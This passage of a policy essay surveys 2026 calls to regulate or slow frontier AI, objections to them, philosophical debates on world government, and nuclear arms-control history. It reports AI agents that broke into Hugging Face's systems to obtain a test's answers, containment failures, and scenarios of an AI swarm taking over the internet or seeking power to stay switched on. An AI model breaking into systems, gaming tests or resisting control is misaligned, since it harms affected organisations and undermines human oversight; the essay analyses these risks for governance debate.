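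Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but still too soft. He said experts are arguing over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or over 90, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers gave similar odds of it collapsing. He also objected to the letter's talk of security measures and oversight, which he thinks would be useless against a machine that can improve itself. Mowshowitz mostly agreed with him about the danger, but argued that a franker letter would have lost many of the signatories who made this one important.

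The Cambridge paper of 28 September explains the employees' worries. Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark were among those who wrote it, all in a personal capacity. They fear an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and squeezes years of progress into months or less. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports their evidence from Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The Cambridge paper also mentions tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could handle research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028.

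Five months of data from one company cannot support a forecast for 2028, and work done under light supervision may be the easier part of the job. But the figure matters for treaties even if the forecast is off by some years, because an explosion of the kind these authors describe could be over in less time than the Biological Weapons Convention took to enter into force.

The October letter, two weeks later, made the narrowest request. It called for an international body to standardise how developers contain their models and to keep a record of failures. According to Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, developers would report every security incident in which containment failed, and the reports would eventually become public. The idea came from talks between AI researchers and computer security specialists, after a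 series of companies disclosed breaches that summer.

Governments could set up such a body without a treaty, by paying for an office and asking companies to cooperate. But companies could then report late or leave things out, and Australia's experience with OpenAI suggests some would. A duty to report would need at least national laws, and a treaty if it were to apply everywhere.

The demands have shifted unevenly, from a treaty in 2023 to national authorities, then to red lines and an outright ban in 2025, and to tools, warnings and incident reports in 2026. They seem to have depended mostly on who was making them. Politicians and celebrities, who would lose nothing by a ban, supported one, while the people who would have to stop work asked only for the means to stop. The containment letter is narrow because it responds to particular events. Hinton and Bengio signed both that letter and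 the call for a ban, so the later requests do not mean they have given up on the earlier ones.

### What the heads of the laboratories want

Jackson wrote in September 2025 that AI companies generally resist outside oversight, but a year later their leaders were asking for it. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay in favour of slowing down, and Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

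In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective, sacrificing themselves for the group. He thought that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

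He still believes that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones of the time. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers can now see what goes wrong by studying current models, so an extra year or two would be worth having. This is a good answer to the common complaint that a slowdown only postpones the problem, though it depends on companies spending the time on safety.

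Under his three-step plan, the outside evaluators would have the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would need government help to agree on a pace, because competition law may forbid rivals from making such an agreement. The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, which he wants only "to the extent this is possible".

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the middle step into an outline for American legislation. The legislation would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit the evaluators. Amodei also proposed limiting how fast AI can improve itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training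 or releases.

The wait would limit how fast improvements can build on each other. A company could go through at most four generations of self-improving models a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait, which is still very fast. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to itself (Parekh 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*). This would allow 26 generations a year, so it probably restrains very little.

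Amodei opposes a pause in AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. An AI treaty could address the first point, because a pause that also bound China, with reliable checks, would not let China get ahead. He mainly disagrees with supporters of a ban about whether developers can make AI safe while they continue to build it. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls on advanced chips while it talks to China. Chinese negotiators may well be reluctant to slow down alongside a country that is trying to hold them back.

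On the same day, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked instead, in *People must remain in control of the future*, for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would agree on the limits and would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman fear that people might be unable to control even a perfectly well-behaved AI if it were far beyond human understanding. On that point they are closer to the ban's supporters than Amodei is. But there is no agreed way to measure how much smarter than people a machine is, and current models are far better than people at some tasks while failing at others, so it is hard to see how this limit could be written into law.

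Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Burnham's global pact that day, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, said the same week that there is no way forward without regulation. None of these men has proposed a treaty text. VandeHei and Allen note that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws, only a voluntary accord the labs had signed at the White House.

The political scientist Dave Karpf doubts that they can be trusted to lead the effort. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he noted that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He also rejected Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to bank supervisors, because banks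 obey supervisors who are backed by the government's power to punish. Amodei seems to have accepted this last point by November, when he wrote that only a legal mandate could ensure that every company complied.

### Is the danger real?

The best-known sceptic among scientists is Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years. He has long argued that language models are a dead end because they learn from text and have little grasp of the physical world. On this view, nobody has yet designed the machine that the treaties are meant to control. He has compared the demand for rules to asking for regulations on jet airliners in 1925, before anyone had built a jet engine. Engineers made air travel safe by improving real aircraft over decades, and he expects AI to become safe the same way. He also says that intelligence does not bring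 a wish to dominate. He thinks people have that wish because they evolved as social animals, and that an AI will pursue only the goals its designers give it.

The comparison with jets no longer holds up well. Language models now do a good part of the research at the companies that make them, and some have broken into other companies' computers. Bengio had also argued against the comparison in his 2024 essay. He wrote that governments cannot wait for human-level AI to arrive, because nobody knows when it will, and treaties and regulators take years or decades to set up. He admitted that most researchers, himself included, had expected ChatGPT's abilities to be decades away.

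LeCun's argument about goals is stronger, and the disagreement over it matters more. Bengio replied that engineers design how an AI learns, not how it behaves, and that what it learns is too complicated for them to inspect. They also cannot write down everything they want it to avoid, so a clever system will find loopholes. An AI that pursues almost any goal may then try to stay switched on or gain power, because both would help it reach that goal. The attack on Hugging Face fits this account fairly well, because the models were trying to get the answers to a test rather than to rule anybody.

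LeCun could reply that people noticed the fault and are fixing it, which is how aviation became safe. This approach works as long as each failure is small enough to learn from. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* predicts that secure containment will take years while AI's abilities grow much faster, so later failures could be larger.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, dismisses the predictions of doom as science fiction. He has a point about the numbers, since Hinton admits that his own estimate is a gut feeling and no accepted method produces such a figure. Governments do not usually sign treaties based on one person's intuition. Huang also said in 2025 that Amodei seems to think AI is so frightening that only his own company should build it, and that developers who want safety should work in the open, where others can check them. According to Parekh, Huang and Amodei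 had been on opposite sides all year over China and open-source AI.

But the lack of a method is no reason to think the risk is low. Huang's confidence is a hunch too. His company sells the chips that a cap on compute would restrict, so he has at least as much money at stake as Amodei.

Surveys are a better guide to what researchers think than letters or chief executives. In the largest, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people in late 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5 per cent, and about 70 per cent wanted safety research to have more priority, but Grace and colleagues did not ask about a treaty. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 machine-learning researchers a slightly more relevant question, which was whom they trusted to manage AI in the public interest.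 The researchers trusted international and scientific organisations more than most technology companies, though people can trust a body such as the UN without wanting it to license their work. Both surveys are now old. They support the claim that ordinary researchers take the danger seriously, but are weak evidence of how many would accept binding international law.

### The costs of acting

Delay would also lead to deaths if AI can cure diseases. Amodei's father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Bengio answers that finding the cure for cancer a bit later may be worth it if this avoids a serious risk of everyone dying.

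A rough calculation supports him. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, unrealistically, that AI could save all of them, so that a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. If the delay lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would still be worthwhile, because it would save on average 80 million of the roughly 8 billion people alive. But someone who puts the total risk at one in ten thousand would reasonably reject the delay, since it couldn't lower the risk by that much. The disagreement about benefits is therefore mostly a disagreement about how great the danger is.

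David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. Audits and risk assessments cost about the same whatever a company's size, so large companies can afford them and start-ups cannot. Sacks also says the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now make for themselves. Amodei could sincerely believe in his rules and still profit from them, so his sincerity does not answer the objection.

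Lawmakers can address much of Sacks's objection by exempting small developers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies its strictest requirements only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An international threshold based on compute would have a similar effect. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety campaigners also worry about smaller models, especially ones people can download and alter. As small models become more capable, governments will have to either lower the threshold, which would prove Sacks right, or leave dangerous models exempt.

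Researchers who depend on open models have more to lose from a ban on publishing model weights than most start-ups do. Universities and poorer countries need the weights to study and adapt a model freely, and a ban would leave them dependent on a few American and Chinese companies. LeCun has argued this for years. Supporters of a ban reply that nobody can recall weights once they are published. Both claims are true, and a treaty would have to set the level of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to publish. There is little reason to restrict open research below that level.

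Some critics, such as Elliot Leavy in Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, worry instead that a slowdown would help China. This is a serious objection to slowing down alone, or only among democracies, but a much weaker one to an AI treaty that China has joined. If anything, it is a reason to seek such a treaty.

Other researchers think talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. When the pause letter appeared in March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the real dangers were exploited workers, stolen data and the growing power of a few companies. People have asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe for this reason. He answered that nobody tells climate campaigners to keep quiet for the sake of children in forced labour. That is fair in public debate, but diplomats can negotiate only a few treaties at once. The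 red lines campaign tried to satisfy both camps by listing mass surveillance alongside self-replicating AI. Governments that use surveillance would be reluctant to sign that list, even if they were willing to ban self-replicating AI.

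## Could a world government control AI, and what would it risk?

Hinton mentioned the idea of a world government in one sentence. Philosophers have argued about it for centuries, and some famous scientists campaigned for it after the atomic bomb. Most of them wanted to end war rather than control a technology, but the problem was similar. Every country might be safer if no country had weapons, or if none built superintelligence yet, but each is afraid to be the only one that stops.

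### Kant's federation

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant regarded a world republic as the ideal, but in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he recommended a federation of states instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted each state to have a constitution that protects its citizens' freedom and equality, and then to join the federation, which would protect every member's freedom without having the powers of a state itself.

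Kant considered a world of separate states a condition of war, yet he preferred it to one power that had absorbed the rest. His reasons were that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that "a soulless despotism" destroys the seed of good and then collapses into anarchy.

Scholars disagree about how far Kant rejected the idea. Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, disputes the standard view that he gave up a world federation even as an ideal, and has argued elsewhere that he objected only to creating a world state by force. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, replies that Kant also feared the world state itself. A ruler with foreign rivals has to leave people free enough to trade and manufacture, or the country falls behind, and free people educate themselves and begin to criticise the ruler. A world ruler would have no rivals, and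 so would lack this reason to leave people free. World affairs would also be too remote from most people's lives to hold their interest.

AI could weaken the first of these protections even in ordinary countries. A government whose AI systems did most of the work and research would depend much less on free and educated citizens.

### After Hiroshima

Three days after the destruction of Hiroshima, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell (1945) began *The Atomic Bomb*, an article arguing that either war or civilisation must end. To end war, he wanted an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs. It would control all uranium, take over the existing bombs and factories, and have enough soldiers to guard them. He thought this authority would be "irresistible", so there would be nothing worse than an occasional brief revolt.

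In *Russell's leviathan*, Lippincott traces this reasoning to the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes argued that people without a common ruler attack one another out of fear, and can escape this only by submitting to a ruler too strong to resist. Russell thought the same was true of states. A promise not to make bombs would leave the fear in place, and in a speech in December 1947 he called a ban on atomic weapons "futile", according to N.Z.P.A.'s *Single World Authority Only Possible Means of Preventing Atomic War*.

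Albert Einstein made a similar point about treaties that autumn in an open letter to the UN, reproduced in The Mahurangi Magazine's *To the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1947). He wrote that nations would give treaties only "lip service" as long as they considered atomic energy and armaments vital to their security. He saw the UN as a step towards a world government and proposed three reforms. The General Assembly, in which every member has a vote, would have authority over the Security Council. Citizens would directly elect the Assembly's delegates. The Assembly would stay in session throughout the transition to deal with threats to peace at once.

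Einstein hoped the Soviet Union would join a world government. If it refused, he thought the other countries should go ahead without it, provided that they included at least two-thirds of the world's major industrial and economic areas, and should let it join later as an equal. In an Atlantic article the same year, quoted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), he said that no member should be free to leave and admitted that this created a risk of civil war.

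The Soviet Union treated all such Western proposals as attempts to impose American capitalism on the world. Four of its leading scientists published a reply to Einstein, which American scientists reprinted with his answer (Vavilov, Frumkin and colleagues (1948), *Doctor Einstein's Mistaken Notions and A Reply to the Soviet Scientists*). The United States was no more willing to give up its armed forces, as Russell had predicted. A 1946 plan for international ownership of atomic energy also failed.

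Russell's second plan was much uglier: while only the United States had the bomb, it could force every other country to disarm or become a close ally, even if that took "one or two wars". Perkins (1994) distinguishes this from a call for immediate attack, since Russell hoped the threat of war would be enough to make the Soviets agree. But a threat works only if the country making it is prepared to carry it out. Anyone who tried this today over AI would be threatening countries that have nuclear weapons.

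Russell and Einstein were too pessimistic about a world without a common government. The nuclear powers have avoided a full-scale war with one another for about eighty years. Luck may have played a large part, but so did fear, because every leader knew that such a war would probably destroy their own country. Fear may restrain an AI race less, since a government can persuade itself that its own superintelligence will obey it.

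### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, made a more general case for a world authority. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and has effective control over major matters such as taxes and the division of territory. A democratic world government could be a singleton, but so could a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine.

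His argument begins with problems in which each country acts sensibly for itself and all end up worse off. In an arms race, for example, each country arms because the others do, and none is safer afterwards. Independent countries can agree to stop, but nobody can force them to keep the agreement, as a singleton could. If such problems threaten everyone's survival, they are a strong reason to want a singleton, provided it is a good one.

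The argument is valid, but a singleton can solve these problems by definition, so it does not follow that any real institution could. A world government with a deadlocked parliament and a weak police force would not be a singleton. People also disagree about whether AI is a problem of this kind, since Bengio does not accept that competition traps the companies.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. He points to a long trend from hunting bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations. The recent record is more mixed. UN membership has grown from 51 states in 1945 to 193, largely because empires broke up. But he also suggests a much faster route, in which whoever gains a decisive lead in AI might use it to prevent everyone else from catching up. If so, rejecting world government would not guarantee a world of independent states,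 because one company or superpower could end up in charge without anyone having voted for it.

### The vulnerable world

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey, because they require several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

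The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
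- People and governments have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

He then considers what could protect such a world. Stopping all new technology is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives would not be enough, because a single murderous person might be able to do the damage. That leaves extremely effective policing inside each state and strong governance over all of them. As an example of such policing, he imagines everyone having to wear a collar with cameras and microphones, while AI watches for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that if the collar cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1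 per cent of world output.

He does not recommend this. He says the hypothesis gives a reason for more surveillance and global governance, roughly in proportion to the chance that it is true, and that he leaves weighing the dangers to others. He sorts the possible black balls into four types, and AI could plausibly produce any of them.

| Type of danger | Bostrom's example | A possible AI version | What a world government could do |
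|---|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Anyone can download a model that designs deadly viruses | Make every state police its own territory |
| Powerful actors gain by risking devastation | Nuclear war in which striking first is safe | Rivals rush to build superintelligence | Forbid the race and inspect laboratories |
| Many small harms add up | Much more severe global warming | Everyone hands decisions to AI in order to keep up with competitors | Set limits for everybody |
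| Nobody notices the danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Experts everywhere wrongly agree that a system is safe | Very little |

The rush to superintelligence is the closest match to what Hinton and Bengio fear, and Bostrom compares it to the race for the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead shown a 1 per cent chance, and that settling the question would have taken another ten years. The leaders of the American bomb project would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. A world government would remove that pressure, but if its scientists shared LeCun's confidence and were wrong, the result could be the same.

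The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes and warns against relying too much on governance. For AI, most of the disagreement is about whether devastation is "extremely likely". Neither Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent estimate for extinction nor the 5 per cent median in the largest survey of researchers meets that standard. Their estimates for devastation would be higher, because Bostrom's definition includes outcomes less severe than extinction, but probably only the most pessimistic researchers would call it extremely likely. A 10 per cent risk of extinction would still justify very strict rules, but it does not prove that civilisation needs a world government to survive.

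Policing is also less necessary for AI, at least at present. Bostrom accepts that giving up one especially dangerous line of research can make sense. Training frontier models takes so many advanced chips that governments could monitor large data centres instead of private homes. That would no longer be enough if someone published the weights of a dangerous model that ran on ordinary computers.

### No rival and no refuge

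The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that people who turn to world government to prevent a catastrophe may cause a worse one. On Econlib (2005), he explains that totalitarian governments have trouble with succession. If they keep their future leaders ignorant of the outside world, they fall dangerously behind their rivals, but a future leader who learns about it may lose faith in the system, as did Mikhail Gorbachev, who had travelled in Western Europe in the 1970s. A totalitarian world government would avoid this dilemma because there would be no outside world for its future leaders to learn about.

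This does not always work. Kim Jong Un, for example, went to school in Switzerland, but North Korea is still a dictatorship. As Bostrom points out, free countries can also limit tyranny by overtaking a badly run state, intervening in it, taking in its refugees or giving its people an example to follow. The law professor Ilya Somin, in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, adds that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere.

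Caplan estimated on Econlib (2008) a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. That figure allows for the chance that no world government ever forms, so the risk would be higher if one did. Somin guessed on The Volokh Conspiracy that, even with a world government in place, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be "far less than 50%". Both numbers are guesses, like Hinton's.

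AI would make a world tyranny harder to end. It could watch everyone at once and replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. It could also keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after his death, which would solve the succession problem Caplan describes. Bostrom thinks surveillance and other security technology might make a singleton permanently stable.

Defenders of world government reply that separate states abuse people too. Koenig-Archibugi argues in *The controversial case for a world government* that a world government may be more plausible and desirable than most people assume, and that it need not lead to tyranny. It could be a federation in which regions keep their own elections, courts and police. Those safeguards would help a lot in normal times, but in a crisis they would last only as long as the people or machines controlling the weapons respected them. With all the serious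 weapons under one authority, people would have no outside power to turn to for help.

A single authority would also be a single point of failure, a worry that Bengio shares. The damage from a failure would depend on what the authority does. If it only forbade dangerous training and then collapsed, the world would be roughly back where it is now. If it built the only superintelligence, one mistake could be irreversible. A body that inspects laboratories is therefore much safer than one that owns the only laboratory, and Russell's proposed authority, which would have been the world's only maker of atomic bombs, is the wrong model in this respect.

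### Votes and armies

A world parliament would need a way to divide its seats. Dividing them by population would give China and India together more than a third, while one vote per country would give Tuvalu as much say as India. Einstein wanted delegates to be directly elected, which would have required free elections in the Soviet Union. It would now require them in China, which does not hold them.

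The political theorist Michael Walzer objects that some cultures and most orthodox religions can survive only with some separation from everyone else. *New Thinking on an Old Dream* quotes the political scientist Anne-Marie Slaughter, who calls world government "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because the world's peoples are too diverse to form a single democratic public. These differences would matter more if a world authority ran a superintelligence, because it would have to decide, for example, whether the AI should help someone mock a king or leave a religion.

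The philosopher Thomas Pogge proposes dividing power so that central bodies have the final say on some matters and states on others. This suits AI fairly well. Few governments want to lose control of AI, but they disagree about what people should use it for, so a central body could handle the risk of losing control and leave decisions about use to each country.

However, no division of powers would persuade states to give up their armies. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that a world government would pursue its own interests at the expense of states, so they have good reason to refuse. Alan Ryan, whom Lippincott quotes, found a gap in Russell's use of Hobbes. If states fear one another so much that only an overwhelming power can save them, it is hard to see how they would trust one another enough to create it.

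Daniel Deudney, another political scientist, now regards a world state as impractical, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He prefers what he calls a "negarchic" order, in which each state accepts limits and obligations because the others do, with no authority above them and no state able to command the rest. One model he has used is the early United States, whose states joined a union but kept their own militias. That union held together for about seventy years before falling into the kind of civil war that Einstein worried about.

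For AI, Deudney's approach might mean that the United States and China each let the other confirm that it was not training a forbidden model. Both countries would remain independent and armed, which avoids the world tyranny Caplan warns about and makes this the most attractive of these ideas. But it would work only if each country could detect cheating early enough to respond.

Alexander Wendt argues that a world state is coming anyway. In his account, states, like people, want others to recognise them as equals, and may fight for that recognition if they are denied it. As weapons spread to smaller powers and groups, such as North Korea and al-Qaeda, great powers find it harder to ignore their demands for recognition. States would first come to expect disputes to be settled peacefully, then protect one another against aggression, and finally accept an authority that can make binding decisions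 about the use of force. They could keep their own armies as long as the authority could command a collective response to threats.

The main criticism of Wendt is that he explains history by its supposed endpoint. A world state that does not exist yet cannot cause anything, and states might settle into some other arrangement or destroy one another first. *New Thinking on an Old Dream* goes further and suggests that nobody can sensibly discuss whether something is inevitable before it exists. That seems too strong, because astronomers can predict eclipses, though they rely on a well-tested theory of orbits and there is no comparable theory of how states behave. Even if Wendt is right, his process could take far longer than developing superintelligence.

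### Is there enough time?

Hinton thinks there may be only a year or two left to prepare. Bostrom doubts that governments can wait until a danger is obvious and then quickly build an institution to handle it. They have to explain the problem, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up the institution. By the time the last country agrees, an earlier one may have changed its mind. Governments knew throughout the Cold War that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, yet they achieved only limited disarmament in several decades.

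Governments have sometimes created international bodies quickly. Diplomats began drafting the plan for the UN in August 1944, and the organisation existed by the end of October 1945. But they did so at the end of a war that killed more than fifty million people. The strongest countries were allies at the time, and they kept their armies and gave themselves vetoes. A serious AI accident might create similar urgency, but it could equally worsen relations if governments blamed each other's laboratories.

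A superpower could act faster than a committee. Bostrom notes that, as far as his hypothesis goes, one dominant country that could impose safety measures on everyone in an emergency would in theory be enough. But a country would probably achieve that dominance by winning the AI race, so it would first have to take the risk the measures are meant to prevent.

A full world government is therefore very unlikely to form in time, but a narrow authority has better prospects. Einstein (1950), in *Arms Can Bring No Security*, wrote of a "restricted world government" concerned with security, though he warned against expecting too much of international control and recalled the failure of Prohibition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is narrower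 still. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and forbid dangerous research, while letting people keep using today's safe AI. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it now, but admit that the political will does not yet exist.

Such a body would address Hinton's original complaint about uneven rules, provided it covered military laboratories too. But its powers might not stay narrow for long. As more of the economy and the armed forces come to depend on frontier AI, whoever decides which models may exist will have a great deal of power over both.

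The hardest case is a United States or China that refuses to stop. An authority with no force of its own could only ask other countries for sanctions, as treaty bodies do now. One with enough force to compel either country would be Russell's irresistible authority, with all the dangers that Kant and Caplan saw. The authority might avoid both problems by controlling the supply of advanced chips, much as Russell wanted to control uranium, but only until a country that wanted to break the rules could make enough of its own.

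## What do the nuclear agreements show?

When scientists began warning in 2023 that AI could cause a catastrophe, nuclear weapons were the obvious comparison, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) noted. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, soon suggested an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as did Bengio. Governments have negotiated over nuclear weapons for eighty years, leaving a record of what they will and will not accept.

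### The plan of 1946

In March 1946, seven months after Hiroshima, the US State Department published *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), a plan much like Russell's. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos laboratory that built the first bombs, was one of its five authors. The report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making material for a bomb. Countries would keep only the safer nuclear activities.

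The five men did not believe that inspection would work by itself. A reactor that produces power also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. If every country could run reactors and mine uranium, inspectors would have to work out what each one intended to do with the material. If only the authority could do so, a mine opened by anyone else would be a "red light", whatever its owner said it was for. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as people usually call the document, also argues that the authority should do its own research, because an authority that only policed others would fall behind the science and fail to recognise new dangers. This is a serious warning for AI, where methods change much faster, but an authority at the forefront of AI would itself be building the technology that people fear.

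President Harry Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept international ownership but added automatic punishment for violations (Carnegie Endowment, 2005), which he wanted no country to be able to veto. The United States would give up its bombs in stages once the controls were in place. Time reported that the speech was well received, though delegates privately complained that the veto clause was "unrealistic".

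Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with disarmament first and controls afterwards. Each order suited the country that proposed it. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, and a UN majority friendly to Washington would have judged any dispute. The Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb of its own, and under Gromyko's plan the Americans would have disarmed before there were controls to detect it.

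In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped them. Better terms would probably not have helped. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* points out that Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would keep his own. The plan also had a practical problem. Uranium turned out to be much more common than people had thought in 1946, so no authority could realistically have owned all of it (Summerscales 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*).

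*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) draws lessons from these years for other technologies and finds, among other things, that radical schemes can attract broad support. Baruch had the support of ten of the twelve governments on the commission, but he also needed the Soviet Union's. An AI plan could likewise win over most of the world and fail because China or the United States rejected it. If the country that leads in AI offers to share control only after everyone else has accepted inspections, it should expect a refusal like Gromyko's.

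### Three inspections or seven

American, British and Soviet diplomats began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. The public feared fallout, the radioactive dust from explosions in the open air, and with reason. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, cite a later US government study that tentatively concluded fallout may have killed more than 11,000 Americans.

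Other countries can easily detect a large explosion in the air. An underground test is harder to identify, because on a seismograph it can look like an earthquake. Western and Soviet scientists had agreed in Geneva that summer that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. But they left unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

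The Americans first wanted 20 such visits a year. By March 1963, The Harvard Crimson reported, they had come down to ten and then seven. President John F. Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three and said any more would amount to spying. A misunderstanding made things worse. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* says the American negotiator Arthur Dean talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviets came away believing Washington would accept two to four inspections, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten.

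Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that the figures of three and seven inspections were political judgments about how much doubt a government could tolerate, and that neither came from a technical expert. A rough calculation supports him. The Americans had got their earlier figure of 20 by planning to check a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about a hundred tremors a year. If inspectors chose among these at random, three visits would give them a 3 per cent chance of reaching the site of a single hidden test, and seven visits 7 per cent. In practice they would have chosen the most suspicious tremors, which would have improved the odds, but it is hard to believe that four extra visits would have decided whether a government dared to cheat.

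Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have found out how weak the Soviet Union was, which gave him a reason to refuse them. A government can therefore refuse inspections even if it intends to keep an agreement. This may well happen with AI if a country is further behind than its rivals believe.

In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of three inspections a year. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could monitor from outside the other's territory. They finished the treaty in ten days. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October.

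The treaty ended open-air testing by the superpowers, which benefited public health, although France and China did not join and kept testing. It did not slow the arms race, because underground tests became routine. The wider ban failed partly because erroneous American data overstated how hard it was to tell a test from an earthquake. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had been ready to accept imperfect checks because he thought some undetected cheating was less risky than having no ban. The same comparison is right for an AI treaty, since no method of checking will catch everything.

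Governments may end up with a similar compromise on AI, limiting only what they can see from outside. They might restrict training in the largest data centres, for example, but not research into how to get the same abilities from fewer chips. Such a treaty would be worth having, though companies would put more effort into that research, much as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

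Kennedy wanted the test ban partly to stop more countries from getting the bomb. In March 1963 he said there might be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Soviet leaders had the same fear, especially about West Germany. This common interest produced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which entered into force in 1970.

The treaty places unequal obligations on its members. The five that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but they have no deadline for giving up their weapons. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards. In return, it can get help with peaceful nuclear technology.

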